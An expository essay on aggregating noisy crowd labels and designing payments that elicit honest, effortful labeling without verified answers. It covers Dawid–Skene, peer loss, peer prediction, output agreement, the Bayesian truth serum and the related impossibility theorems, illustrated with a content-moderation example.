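A majority vote counts every worker equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that uses the labels themselves to estimate how much weight each worker's answers should get. It alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the workers' error rates, since either would be easy to calculate if the other were known.

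Suppose that five workers label the 1,000 easy posts, three of them carefully, while two always answer "acceptable". A majority vote flags a post only if all three careful workers do, so it finds just 146 of the 200 abusive posts. The Dawid–Skene method proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the share of votes. A post that two of the five workers flagged has a 40 percent chance of being abusive.
2. Treat these chances as if they were correct, and estimate how often each worker flags abusive posts and how often she flags acceptable ones.
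3. Use these rates to calculate a new chance for each post.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a post is abusive are

(share of abusive posts / share of acceptable posts) × the product, over all workers, of P(her label if abusive) / P(her label if acceptable)

After the first pass through step 2, the estimated share of abusive posts is 15.6 percent. Each careful worker appears to flag 76.9 percent of abusive posts and 16.6 percent of acceptable ones. The two shirkers answer "acceptable" whatever the post, so their fraction is 1/1 and they drop out of the product. For a post with two flags the odds are 0.185 × (0.769/0.166)² × (0.231/0.834), or about 1.10 to 1, which is a chance of 52 percent. The next rounds sharpen the estimates:

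| Round | Abusive posts a careful worker flags | Acceptable posts she flags | Chance of abuse with three flags | With two flags | With one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | not yet estimated | not yet estimated | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 77% | 17% | 95% | 52% | 6% |
| 2 | 88% | 11% | 99% | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 99% | 68% | 3% |

By the third round, the method has recovered the careful workers' true error rates without any known correct answers. If the requester flags every post with an estimated chance of abuse above 50 percent, she finds 194 of the 200 abusive posts, as many as if she had hired only the three careful workers. She also wrongly flags 22 acceptable posts, compared with about one under the majority vote.

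### Peer loss

The Dawid–Skene method needs several labels for each post. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, proposed a correction that works with one, by changing how the model trains. A loss function measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. For item n, peer loss is

ℓ(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) − ℓ(f(xₙ₁), ỹₙ₂)

Here ℓ is an ordinary loss, f(x) is the model's prediction for item x, and ỹ is the possibly wrong label. Items n₁ and n₂ are two others chosen at random. The second term compares the prediction for one with the label of the other, so it measures how well the model would match the labels by chance. Liu and Guo adapted the idea from payment rules, including one by Dasgupta and Ghosh, that reward workers only for agreeing more often than chance.

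In the moderation task, let the loss be 1 when the prediction and label differ and 0 when they match. A model that always predicts "acceptable" differs from a careful worker's labels on 26 percent of easy posts. It differs from the labels of unrelated posts just as often, so its peer loss is zero. A perfect model differs from the worker's labels on 10 percent of posts and from unrelated labels 35.6 percent of the time, so its peer loss is −0.256. Measured against the correct labels, its peer loss would be −0.32.

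The ratio between these last two numbers is 0.8, and Liu and Guo prove that it is the same for every model:

expected peer loss on noisy labels = (1 − e₊ − e₋) × expected peer loss on correct labels

The rate e₊ is how often an abusive post gets the label "acceptable", and e₋ is how often an acceptable post gets the label "abusive". Both are 10 percent here. Wrong labels only multiply the loss by a constant, so they don't change which model has the lowest loss, and the requester doesn't need to know either rate.

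The proof assumes that e₊ and e₋ add up to less than 1 and that they are the same for every post with a given true label. The theory is also weaker when one label is much more common. If half the posts were abusive, the model with the lowest peer loss would also make the fewest mistakes. Otherwise, Liu and Guo guarantee only that its error rate exceeds the best possible by no more than the difference between the two labels' shares. If 80 percent of posts are acceptable and 20 percent are abusive, that difference is 60 percentage points, so the guarantee is very weak. Giving the second term the right weight restores the stronger result, but calculating that weight requires some knowledge of the error rates. In their experiments, Liu and Guo chose the weight by testing values on held-out noisy labels.

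Liu and Guo tested peer loss by reversing labels at random in standard datasets. On one dataset with equal class sizes and 40 percent of both labels reversed, peer loss reached 81.9 percent accuracy, compared with 62.6 percent for ordinary training. On a well-known set of small photographs with 40 percent wrong labels, the gain was less than 2 percentage points. On another dataset with unequal classes, peer loss reached 67.2 percent, while a competing correction reached 86.0 percent.

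### When the repair fails

Workers who always answer "acceptable" have an e₊ of 1 and an e₋ of 0, so the factor in Liu and Guo's equation is zero and every model has the same expected peer loss. If only some workers shirk, the factor is proportional to the share who label carefully. For easy posts, it is 0.8 when everybody does, 0.4 when half do, and 0.08 when a tenth do.

The Dawid–Skene method fails more abruptly. If only two of the five workers are careful, their answers can combine in four ways, and only three of the four frequencies are independent because they add up to 100 percent. The requester has to use these three numbers to estimate five unknowns: the share of abusive posts and two error rates for each careful worker. Many different solutions fit equally well, however many posts the workers label.

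Shared errors are worse, because the method then produces a confident wrong answer. Suppose that two workers are careful and the other three flag every post with a swear word. Of the 1,000 posts, 200 are abusive and 200 contain a swear word, with 100 posts in both groups. The three workers always agree with each other, so the method treats their labels as correct and estimates that they never make a mistake, although they miss half of the abusive posts. The careful workers appear to catch only 50 percent of abusive posts, when they actually catch 90 percent, and to wrongly flag 20 percent of acceptable ones, when they actually flag 10 percent. Labeling more posts increases the method's confidence in these wrong estimates.

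Less extreme patterns also violate the assumptions. Pan and colleagues point out that many corrections assume uniform error rates, but errors in preference data depend on the item, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Luo and colleagues' method handled random reversals well but had larger errors in simulations where the reversals depended on a feature of the items.

Cleaning the labels also doesn't change the workers' incentives. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose reputation systems assess workers but don't give them a reason to report truthfully. In the first Dawid–Skene example, the two shirkers contribute nothing and still come out 2 cents a post ahead of the three careful workers. If one careful worker notices this and stops looking at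 the posts, only two are left and the method no longer works.

The requester could dismiss everyone with high estimated error rates. That would remove workers who always answer "acceptable", but in the crowd that looks for swear words, it would remove the two who read the posts. Anyone who wanted to keep the job would learn to look for swear words too.

If enough workers look at the posts, cleaning can make up for some of the missing effort, but the requester has to pay for more labels. When half the workers shirk on easy posts, peer loss retains half as much signal per label, so she needs at least four times as many labels to learn as much. What she could have learned from one 5-cent label now costs at least 20 cents, most of it for labels from workers who didn't look or for extra labels to make up for them. If nobody looks, she can't get the information however many labels she buys, because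 the labels don't depend on what the posts contain.

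## How is the problem stated formally, and what is provably impossible?

The payment has to get workers to look at the posts, because cleaning the labels can't. Theorists have proved two limits on what a payment can achieve when the true labels are never revealed. First, practically any payment rule has an equilibrium in which workers ignore the posts. Second, no rule can make honesty strictly the best choice for a worker who knows something that her colleagues know nothing about.

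### From product reviews to crowd work

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) proposed paying each online product reviewer according to how well her review predicted a later buyer's. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), they explain why a review site often can't judge reviews against the facts. A product's quality may have no objective measure, and only its owners know how often it breaks down. Some raters control the outcome. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can make her own negative rating come true. Other facts become known too late to motivate raters.

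Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, started from opinion surveys, where no public test can show whether an answer is truthful. His method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

Crowd work brought the question to labeling, and several papers formulated it in 2013. Waggoner and Chen (2013) describe their paper, *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, as the first formal definition and general analysis of the problem. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, instead credit a 2013 paper by Witkowski and Parkes, and their literature review also credits Dasgupta and Ghosh. The accounts differ partly because Dong and colleagues use the problem's name for getting workers to make an effort, whereas Waggoner and Chen ask when people will honestly report what they already know. The applications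 have also kept changing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives as its first example the human preferences that AI companies collect to train language models.

### States, partitions and rewards

Waggoner and Chen begin with a finite list of possible states of the world. A state settles everything that matters, including what each worker notices. For one easy post and two careful workers, eight states are enough:

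| State | The post is | Worker 1 sees | Worker 2 sees | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abusive | abuse | abuse | 16.2% |
| 2 | abusive | abuse | no abuse | 1.8% |
| 3 | abusive | no abuse | abuse | 1.8% |
| 4 | abusive | no abuse | no abuse | 0.2% |
| 5 | acceptable | abuse | abuse | 0.8% |
| 6 | acceptable | abuse | no abuse | 7.2% |
| 7 | acceptable | no abuse | abuse | 7.2% |
| 8 | acceptable | no abuse | no abuse | 64.8% |

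A worker learns only which group of states contains the true state, and her groups together form her partition. Worker 1 has two groups. If the post looks abusive to her, she knows the state is 1, 2, 5 or 6, but she can't tell state 1, in which she is right, from state 5, in which she and her colleague are both wrong.

The probabilities and the partitions together make up the information structure. A worker who knows this structure can calculate what her own impression implies about her colleague's. When worker 1 sees abuse, which happens 26 percent of the time, the chance that worker 2 also sees it is 17/26, or 65 percent. When worker 1 sees none, the chance that worker 2 sees abuse is 9/74, or 12 percent.

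The workers then submit their reports without talking to each other, and worker i earns

hᵢ(I, a₁, …, aₙ)

where I is the information structure and a₁ to aₙ are the reports of all n workers. Two things are missing from this formula, and their absence defines the problem. One is the outcome, meaning whatever the requester does with the labels. A bidder in an auction cares who gets the painting, but these workers care only about their reward. The other is the true state. The scoring rules that work for weather forecasters contain y, the settled truth, and here the requester has nothing to put in its place except other people's reports.

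Real workers may not fully meet the first condition. A moderator who uses the platform herself may want abusive posts removed, which gives her a reason to be honest that the requester doesn't have to pay for. The theorems describe what payments can achieve without such a motive.

### Why lazy equilibria survive

Workers who always answer "acceptable" follow an uninformative strategy, and so do workers who pick their labels by a lottery whose odds don't depend on the post. To find out when such strategies form an equilibrium, Waggoner and Chen imagine a stripped-down game in which the workers choose reports and earn money by the same formula but never see a post. They prove that the real game has an uninformative equilibrium exactly when the stripped-down game has an equilibrium of any kind. The proof takes four steps:

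1. An uninformative strategy is a fixed lottery over reports. So is every strategy in the stripped-down game, where the workers have nothing else to go on.
2. Suppose that all of a worker's colleagues ignore the posts. What she sees then gives her no clue to what they will report.
3. Her reward depends only on the reports and on the information structure, which doesn't change from post to post. Each report she could make therefore has the same expected reward after every impression.
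4. If a lottery is her best choice in the stripped-down game, it is also her best choice in the real game, whatever she has seen. The same reasoning works in reverse.

John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many choices has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. Moderators who choose between "acceptable" and "abusive" have two choices each, so some uninformative equilibrium exists whatever payment formula the requester uses.

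She could try to get around the theorem by paying for disagreement. Suppose each of two workers earns 5 cents whenever their labels differ. They now earn nothing if both always answer "acceptable". But if one always answers "acceptable" and the other always answers "abusive", both earn 5 cents on every post and neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose labels by tossing coins.

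Asking for probabilities instead of labels gives workers infinitely many possible reports, but the result still holds if the rewards change continuously with the reports. Some games have no equilibrium. For example, if a prize goes to whoever names the larger number, a player who doesn't win could always have won by naming a larger one. Nobody had turned such a game into a useful payment rule, and Waggoner and Chen noted that every mechanism in the literature had uninformative equilibria.

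In their model, workers get their impressions for free. The problem is worse when looking costs 2 cents. If a worker's colleagues all ignore the posts, she can't use what she sees to earn more, so looking only loses her 2 cents.

The theorem leaves open how much the lazy equilibrium pays and whether workers will settle on it. A requester can still try to make honest work pay more than the lazy equilibrium, and much of the later research does this.

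Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, had already found a related limit for programs that estimate which workers are reliable. They treat such programs as a game in which each worker wants to look well informed so that she keeps getting work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are abusive and 200 contain an exclamation mark, which has nothing to do with abuse. In one batch, all the workers correctly flag the abusive posts. In another, they all flag the posts with exclamation marks. A program given only the labels receives 200 unanimous flags both times, so it must either rate everybody as reliable in both batches or fail to rate the accurate workers as reliable in the first.

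Della Penna and Reid describe a bilingual translator who knows that the word that sounds most like the original is wrong, but who may still choose it because she expects her colleagues to. A requester can test for this shortcut only after thinking of it.

### The moderator who knows the slang

Under the flat rate of 5 cents, a worker who has already looked earns the same whether she reports what she saw or lies, so universal honesty is an equilibrium, but only a weak one. The payment gives her a reason to be honest only if an honest report earns strictly more than a dishonest one.

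Waggoner and Chen proved that no payment rule can do this in every information structure without the requester knowing which one she faces. A case with one expert among uninformed colleagues is enough to prove this.

Suppose some posts contain a slang term that only one moderator understands. The term is an insult in 20 percent of these posts and a joke in the rest, and she can always tell which from the context. Her colleagues cannot tell the insults from the jokes.

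1. Since the colleagues see no difference between an insult and a joke, they report the same way in both cases. Say they always answer "acceptable".
2. Given those reports, the payment formula assigns the expert some amount A if she answers "abusive" and some amount B if she answers "acceptable". Neither amount depends on what the term meant, because the meaning appears nowhere in the formula.
3. If A is larger than B, she earns more by answering "abusive" even when the term was a joke. If B is larger, she earns more by answering "acceptable" even when it was an insult. If they are equal, honesty earns her nothing extra.

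Raising the payments changes A and B, but the argument still holds. It also holds for any number of colleagues, whether or not they randomize their answers. If the rule pays 5 cents for matching a colleague, the expert loses 5 cents every time she correctly flags an insult.

Waggoner and Chen present this as a limit on payment rules that ignore the information structure, but for this expert it also applies to rules that use it. Even a requester who knew exactly which moderator understood the slang, and how often the term was an insult, would receive the same reports from everyone else in both cases.

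Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, made the point precise. They call an information structure stochastically relevant if, for any two different signals s and t that a worker might receive,

P(the others' signals | s) ≠ P(the others' signals | t)

The condition is that whatever a worker sees must change what she expects her colleagues to have seen. If it fails, no payment can make honest reporting of signals strictly best, even when the requester knows the whole information structure. If it holds and the requester knows the structure, Zhang and Chen show how to construct a payment that does. Easy posts meet the condition because seeing abuse raises the chance that a colleague also sees it, from 12 to 65 percent, but the slang posts do not.

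*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on doing economic theory with language models, describes an attempt to elicit honest grades by comparing graders' reports. The attempt failed the reviewing step of the paper's research method. The paper notes that when the statistic used for scoring is independent of what a grader saw, she does at least as well by giving a constant answer as by being honest.

Zhang and Chen think most real situations meet the condition, and Miller and colleagues prove that it fails only by coincidence in their model of product reviews. But in that model, all the raters try the same product and are equally good at judging it, so nobody is an expert.

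Even when the condition holds, it may hold by too little to be useful. Suppose the other moderators have a faint sense of the slang and flag 22 percent of the insults and 20 percent of the jokes. The requester knows these rates, so she can treat the expert's label as a forecast of whether a colleague will flag the post, and score that forecast with the quadratic rule. Working out what each post means improves the expert's score by an average of 0.00008 over answering "acceptable" every time. To cover the 2 cents that this effort costs the expert, the requester would have to pay more than $250 times the score. She could subtract a fixed sum to keep the average payment low, but the payment for a single post would still swing by at least $140 depending on whether one colleague flagged it.

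Few people would accept that gamble for a 5-cent task. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* criticizes existing payment rules for assuming that a worker values a score in proportion to its size, which excludes anyone who dislikes risk. It proposes rules that make honesty best for any worker who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates the expert's position with the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this but is paid for agreeing with others has good reason to answer "Florida". *Divide and Confer* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which every person holds a unique and indispensable piece of information, so nobody's report can be used to check anyone else's. This case matters to requesters who pay specialists by the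 hour, because they often hire a specialist for knowledge that few others have.

### When accuracy depends on effort

Waggoner and Chen's model leaves out the 2 cents. Dasgupta and Ghosh put the cost of looking into the model itself. Every item has one of two hidden types, such as acceptable or abusive, and for each item a worker makes two choices:

- **Effort.** With no effort, she pays no cost and her impression is correct half the time. With full effort, she pays a cost c and her impression is correct with probability p, which may differ from worker to worker. The requester doesn't need to know p.
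- **Reporting.** She decides how to turn her impression into a label. Every possible way of doing so is a mixture of four simple ones: report the impression, report the opposite, always give one label, or always give the other.

In the moderation task, c is 2 cents and p is 90 or 70 percent, depending on the post.

When a worker makes no effort, her impression has an accuracy of one half, no better than a coin toss. She can still be right 80 percent of the time by ignoring it and always answering "acceptable."

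Survey respondents usually have their opinions already, so the designer of a survey payment can treat the quality of those opinions as given. The original peer-prediction method builds that quality into its payment formula. In labeling, however, quality depends on the effort workers choose after they learn the payment rule.

Suppose the requester assumes that everyone looks carefully at easy posts. On these posts, the requester treats the label "abusive" as a forecast that a colleague will flag the post with probability 65 percent, treats "acceptable" as a forecast of 12 percent, and scores the forecast with the quadratic rule. If everyone does look, workers earn the most on average by answering honestly. But if half of the colleagues always answer "acceptable", then when a careful worker sees abuse, the chance that a randomly chosen colleague will flag the post is only 33 percent. That is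 closer to 12 than to 65, so the worker earns more on average by answering "acceptable". This happens once about 41 percent of the colleagues always answer "acceptable", and the remaining careful workers then have a reason to stop looking too.

Surveys are also harder than labeling because a survey question may have no true answer, so an honest respondent may be in a small minority. Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, assume that a careful worker is right more often than not. Surveys have the advantage that they can put one question to thousands of people. A requester who pays for every label can afford only a few per post, so she needs a payment rule that works with those few.

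Since lazy equilibria are so hard to remove, Dasgupta and Ghosh aim only to make full effort and honest reporting an equilibrium that pays workers at least as much as any other. They do this with a payment that compares workers across several items.

### When people don't know their own preferences

A worker who labels preferences may have to spend effort finding out what she prefers. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies a similar problem in market research. A researcher wants to know how much people would value a new product if they understood it properly, and each person can learn her value with some effort. The researcher can recruit any number of people, spend any amount of money and design any experiment, but he doesn't know how the values are distributed.

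Camara and colleagues ask which statistics of the population's values he can learn. He elicits a statistic strongly if, as the sample grows, every equilibrium of the experiment reveals it. He elicits it weakly if at least one equilibrium reveals it and none leaves him with a worse estimate than he could have made if nobody had learned anything.

He can strongly elicit only constant statistics, which he knows without asking. This is true even if some people always learn their values without effort. He can weakly elicit only the population's average value, or a fixed multiple of it plus a constant.

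To see why averages are special, suppose that half of the population would value the product at $20 and the other half at nothing, independently of each other. If people don't find out which group they belong to, each of them is willing to pay $10. The average of their answers is still correct, because the individual errors cancel out. But if the researcher wants to know how many people would pay at least $15, the right answer is half, and nobody's answer is above $10. He can't tell this population from one in which everybody has looked into the product and values it at $10.

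A developer who wants to know what share of people would prefer one chatbot response after careful reading is also counting how many people's values lie above a cutoff, so the result is a warning for that developer, though not a proof. Camara and colleagues caution that their results, both positive and negative, may not carry over to peer prediction. Their researcher can sell the product to participants, which gives participants a reason to report honestly what they are willing to pay. A requester who collects labels has nothing comparable to offer. But workers who label the same post are all learning about the same thing, so their reports can be more useful as checks on each other.

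### Ways around the theorems

The theorems still allow payments that work in only some information structures. A requester can assume, for example, that workers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. To help experts, Kong and Schoenebeck instead assume that people who know more also know what people who know less believe. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine can predict that most others will say Florida, but someone who believes it is Florida can't predict the experts' answer. Under their scheme, workers report their own answer and the answers that less informed colleagues would give, and they earn more for the deeper information. Zhang and Chen's theorem implies that even this scheme can't help an expert if nobody else's report depends on what she knows.

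Knowing the prior probabilities helps when the colleagues are informed. Suppose two careful workers label a hard post. Any payment based on their two labels sets a cutoff. A worker earns more on average by answering "abusive" if she thinks the chance that her colleague will answer "abusive" is on one side of the cutoff, and by answering "acceptable" if it is on the other. If 20 percent of posts are abusive, that chance is 34 percent when she sees no abuse and 45 percent when she does, so the cutoff must lie between these two figures to reward honest answers. If the posts come from a queue of user complaints and 80 percent of them are abusive, it must lie between 55 and 66 percent. No single payment works for both queues, so a requester who doesn't know which queue she has can't tell which payment to use.

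The requester can get some of this knowledge by asking the workers extra questions. In Zhang and Chen's version, which needs at least three workers, each worker first reports her own signal, then sees one colleague's report and predicts what the remaining workers saw. The requester pays her for the accuracy of her own prediction and of the prediction a colleague made after seeing her report. Honest reports lead to better predictions, and the requester doesn't need to know any probabilities. The method requires a slightly stronger condition than stochastic relevance, and Zhang and Chen left open whether the gap can be closed. A moderator also has to do much more than choose between two labels.

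A requester can also settle for learning only part of what workers know. Waggoner and Chen show that paying workers when their answers agree can elicit whatever is common knowledge among them, which would exclude the meaning of the slang.

None of these approaches removes the lazy equilibria. The theorem about those equilibria covers payments that use the information structure, and it applies to predictions as well as labels. To remove the equilibria, the requester needs some source of truth, such as a few items with trusted answers or a few workers she knows to be honest. If a specialist who understands the slang checks some of the posts, and the requester pays for correct labels on those, the amounts A and B then depend on whether the term was an insult.

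Researchers disagree about how much checking this takes. Della Penna and Reid conclude that a small amount of trusted data is enough to rule out the equilibria in which everyone reports the shared prejudice. Dasgupta and Ghosh write that the few items a requester can afford to check are too few to motivate effort. Both can be right, because Della Penna and Reid's workers already have their impressions and need only a reason to report them, while Dasgupta and Ghosh's workers must also be paid enough to make looking worth the effort.

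## Can a payment based on one question reward an honest answer?

A requester without trusted answers can still compare the labels that several workers give to the same post. Researchers have found three main ways to base a payment on this comparison. Under output agreement, workers earn money when their labels match. Under peer prediction, the requester treats each label as a forecast of another worker's label and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Under the Bayesian truth serum, workers also predict how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than they predicted.

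All three rely on the correlation between a worker's impression and a colleague's. A careful worker sees abuse in 38 percent of hard posts, and two careful workers both see it in 17 percent. If she sees abuse, the probability that an honest, careful colleague will answer "abusive" is therefore 0.17/0.38, or 0.447, compared with 0.339 if she sees none. Any reward for honesty has to come from this difference of 11 percentage points.

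### Paying workers to agree

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish turned output agreement into a computer game in 2004. In the ESP Game, two players who can't communicate see the same image and type words that describe it. When both have typed the same word, they score points and move on, and the word becomes a label for the image. Waggoner and Chen (2014) report in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that the game collected labels for over 100 million images. The game pairs players at random and bars certain words to prevent collusion (Lehmann, 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*).

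A player who recognizes a woodcock has good reason to type "bird", since her partner may not know the species. The image then gets a label that is correct but less informative than "woodcock".

Moderators face the same temptation, and the result is worse. Suppose two moderators label posts that are hard to judge, and each earns 5 cents when their labels match. One sees abuse in a post and expects her colleague to be careful and honest. She would earn an average of 2.2 cents by answering "abusive" and 2.8 cents by answering "acceptable". "Acceptable" also pays more when she sees no abuse, so she always gives that answer. Her colleague can work this out and do the same.

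A larger bonus doesn't make honest work more worthwhile on hard posts. With an honest colleague, a careful and honest worker matches on 58 percent of them, while someone who answers "acceptable" without looking matches on 62 percent. Honesty does earn more on easy posts, where a worker who sees abuse expects her colleague to see it too with probability 0.65. But looking raises her matches only from 74 to 82 percent, so the bonus has to exceed 25 cents before the extra matches earn her more than the 2 cents her effort costs.

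Waggoner and Chen showed that agreement payments can reliably elicit workers' common knowledge, meaning facts that they all know, all know that they all know, and so on without end. Under any payment that rises as two answers get closer, both workers giving the best answer according to their common knowledge is a strict equilibrium, meaning either would lose by deviating alone. If both workers can tell birds from other animals and each knows this about the other, "bird" is a safe answer.

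A moderator's impression of a post is never common knowledge, even on easy posts, because she can't be sure that her colleague saw the same thing. The moderators do have common knowledge that 80 percent of posts are acceptable, so in the equilibrium the theorem guarantees, both always answer "acceptable". A requester can do better by choosing workers who have more common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen suggested in their earlier paper that a group of experts could give high-quality answers if the answers are common knowledge among them. For example, two moderators who both understand a slang term, and know this about each other, can safely flag a post that uses it.

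### How reasoning about a partner can go wrong

Workers don't always reach even the common-knowledge answer. In an example by Waggoner and Chen, two players have to say whether a hidden symbol is more likely to be a star or a triangle, and each earns 1 if their answers match. There are three possible states:

| State | Probability | Symbol | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
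| 1 | 0.40 | Star | It is state 1 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Triangle | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Triangle | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 3 |

The players' common knowledge doesn't rule out any of the states, so the best answer according to it is "triangle", which is right 60 percent of the time. But suppose that they start from honest answers and think about each other:

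1. Player 1 honestly answers "star" in state 1 and "triangle" in the other two.
2. When player 2 knows that it is state 1 or 2, state 1 is more likely, so she expects to hear "star" and answers "star". In state 3 she answers "triangle".
3. When player 1 knows that it is state 2 or 3, state 2 is more likely, and in state 2 her partner answers "star". She therefore switches to "star", which she now gives in every state.
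4. Player 2 then does best to answer "star" in every state too.

In state 3, both players know the symbol is a triangle and both answer "star". Waggoner and Chen show that this can happen even when the symbol is almost always a triangle.

Asking for an average is safer. Suppose the players state the probability of a triangle and lose money in proportion to the squared distance between their statements. The same back-and-forth reasoning then makes both statements converge to 60 percent, whatever the state. Waggoner and Chen prove that this always works for averages and suggest such payments for tasks like estimating the number of cells in a microscope image. But the requester still learns only what the players have in common, and nothing that just one of them saw.

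### Turning a label into a forecast

Agreement payments fail on hard posts because even when a worker has seen abuse, a colleague is still more likely to answer "acceptable" than "abusive". Miller and colleagues solved this problem with the peer-prediction method, published in 2005. For each worker, the requester picks a colleague as the reference rater. She uses the worker's label to calculate the probability that the reference rater will answer "abusive", then scores that probability against the reference rater's actual label, as she would score a weather forecast.

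On hard posts, the label "abusive" becomes a forecast of 0.447 and the label "acceptable" becomes a forecast of 0.339. Under the quadratic rule, there are four possible scores:

| Worker's label | Forecast | Score if the colleague answers "abusive" | Score if the colleague answers "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.447 | 0.695 | 0.800 |
| Acceptable | 0.339 | 0.563 | 0.885 |

A worker who sees abuse earns 0.753 on average by answering "abusive" and 0.741 by answering "acceptable". Lying lowers her average payment by about 0.012, the square of the distance between the two forecasts. A worker who sees no abuse loses the same amount by answering "abusive".

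The worker doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the requester's arithmetic and believe that her colleague is careful and honest. If the colleague isn't, answering honestly may no longer be the worker's best choice.

A penalty of 0.012 is small, but the requester can multiply all the scores by the same number without changing which answer is best. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiple also makes effort worthwhile, as long as the other workers look and report honestly. A worker who looks at each post instead of always answering "acceptable" changes her label on 38 percent of hard posts and gains 0.012 on each, an average of about 0.0045 per hard post. A point therefore has to be worth about $4.46 to cover 2 cents of effort.

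At that rate the average payment would be $3.42 a post. The requester can lower it by subtracting amounts that the worker can't influence, as Miller and colleagues do to make payments among a group of raters add up to zero. Suppose she subtracts the lower of the two scores in each column of the table. This leaves an agreement bonus with unequal amounts. Each worker earns about 59 cents if both answer "abusive", about 38 cents if both answer "acceptable", and nothing if they disagree. The average payment falls to about 26 cents. Unlike the equal bonus of 5 cents, this one rewards honesty on hard posts because it pays more for agreement on the rarer label.

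The order in which workers report also matters. If each worker sees the earlier labels, the requester can score her against the next worker, but the last worker has nobody after her. She has no reason to be honest, so the worker before her can't rely on her label, and the same problem then affects each earlier worker, back to the first. Miller and colleagues fix this by collecting the last few reports as a group, before any member can see the others' labels.

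### What the requester has to know

To calculate the forecasts, the requester needs the information structure. In this example, she has to know that 20 percent of posts are abusive and that careful workers label 70 percent of hard posts correctly.

A rough estimate of the share of posts that are abusive may be enough to set bonuses that reward honesty. Suppose two workers each earn 59 cents if they both answer "abusive" and 38 cents if they both answer "not abusive". A worker then does better to answer "abusive" whenever she thinks the chance that her colleague will do so is above 39 percent. On hard posts, honesty therefore remains an equilibrium for workers who have looked at the post, as long as between about 12 and 41 percent of posts are abusive. In the queue of user complaints, 80 percent are abusive, so the same bonuses would not reward honesty there.

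Miller and colleagues discuss estimating the probabilities from past reviews. This only works if the reviewers were careful and honest. A requester who has paid flat rates in the past has little reason to assume they were.

Waggoner and Chen add that people who give the same answer may hold different beliefs. Two diners may both give a restaurant four stars, one despite being hard to please and the other because she loves Chinese food. The picky diner should expect higher ratings from other people than the enthusiast should, so the requester can't use the same forecast for both. Strict and lenient moderators differ in the same way.

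### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum replaces the requester's knowledge with the workers' own predictions. Each worker gives her label and estimates what share of the other workers will choose each label. Her score is

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(pⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the label she gave, x̄ₖ is the share of workers who gave that label, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that workers predicted for it. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) pⱼ is the share she predicted for label j, the sum covers all the labels, and α is a positive number that the requester chooses.

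The part before the plus sign is the information score. It is positive if her label is more common than the workers collectively predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose that a very large number of careful workers label each hard post. Those who see abuse predict that 44.7 percent of the others will answer "abusive", and those who see none predict 33.9 percent. With natural logarithms, the information scores are:

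| The post is | Share who answer "abusive" | Share predicted (geometric mean) | Score for answering "abusive" | Score for answering "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 70% | 41% | 0.53 | −0.66 |
| Acceptable | 30% | 37% | −0.20 | 0.11 |

A worker who sees abuse in a hard post knows there is a 0.37 probability that the post is abusive. If she answers "abusive", her expected information score is 0.37 × 0.53 − 0.63 × 0.20, or about 0.07. If she answers "acceptable", it is about −0.17. The honest answer pays more on average, even though she thinks the post is probably acceptable and that most of her colleagues will say so.

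Her impression raises her estimate of how common that impression is. She expects 44.7 percent of workers to answer "abusive", but she knows that colleagues who saw no abuse will predict a lower share. She therefore expects "abusive" to be more common than the group predicts.

The truth serum also gives workers more reason to look at each post, because a crowd's labels carry much more information about it than one colleague's label. With α set to 1, a point needs to be worth only about 20 cents to cover the effort. An honest worker's pay then varies by less than 30 cents from post to post, compared with up to 59 cents under the simplified peer-prediction bonus. But the requester has to pay the whole crowd. If 100 workers look at each of 1,000 posts, their effort alone costs $2,000.

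The requester doesn't need to know how many posts are abusive or how accurate the workers are, but the workers have to agree about both. Prelec assumes that they share a prior, that their impressions are independent once the true label is fixed, and that two workers hold the same beliefs exactly when they have the same impression. Lehmann points out that people's priors often differ widely in published datasets. The workers' predictions make it easy to check for a shared prior, but he found no study that reported checking.

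When workers have different priors, an honest answer can earn less than a dishonest one. Suppose a moderator has just come from the complaints queue and believes that 80 percent of posts are abusive, while she knows that her new colleagues assume 20 percent. A hard post looks acceptable to her, but given her prior, she still thinks it is abusive with probability 0.63. She therefore expects the honest answer, "acceptable", to earn −0.38 and "abusive" to earn 0.26.

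### Versions for small groups

Requesters can rarely afford a crowd for every post, so researchers looked for versions of the Bayesian truth serum that need only a few workers. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes introduced the robust Bayesian truth serum, which works with as few as three workers on questions with two possible answers.

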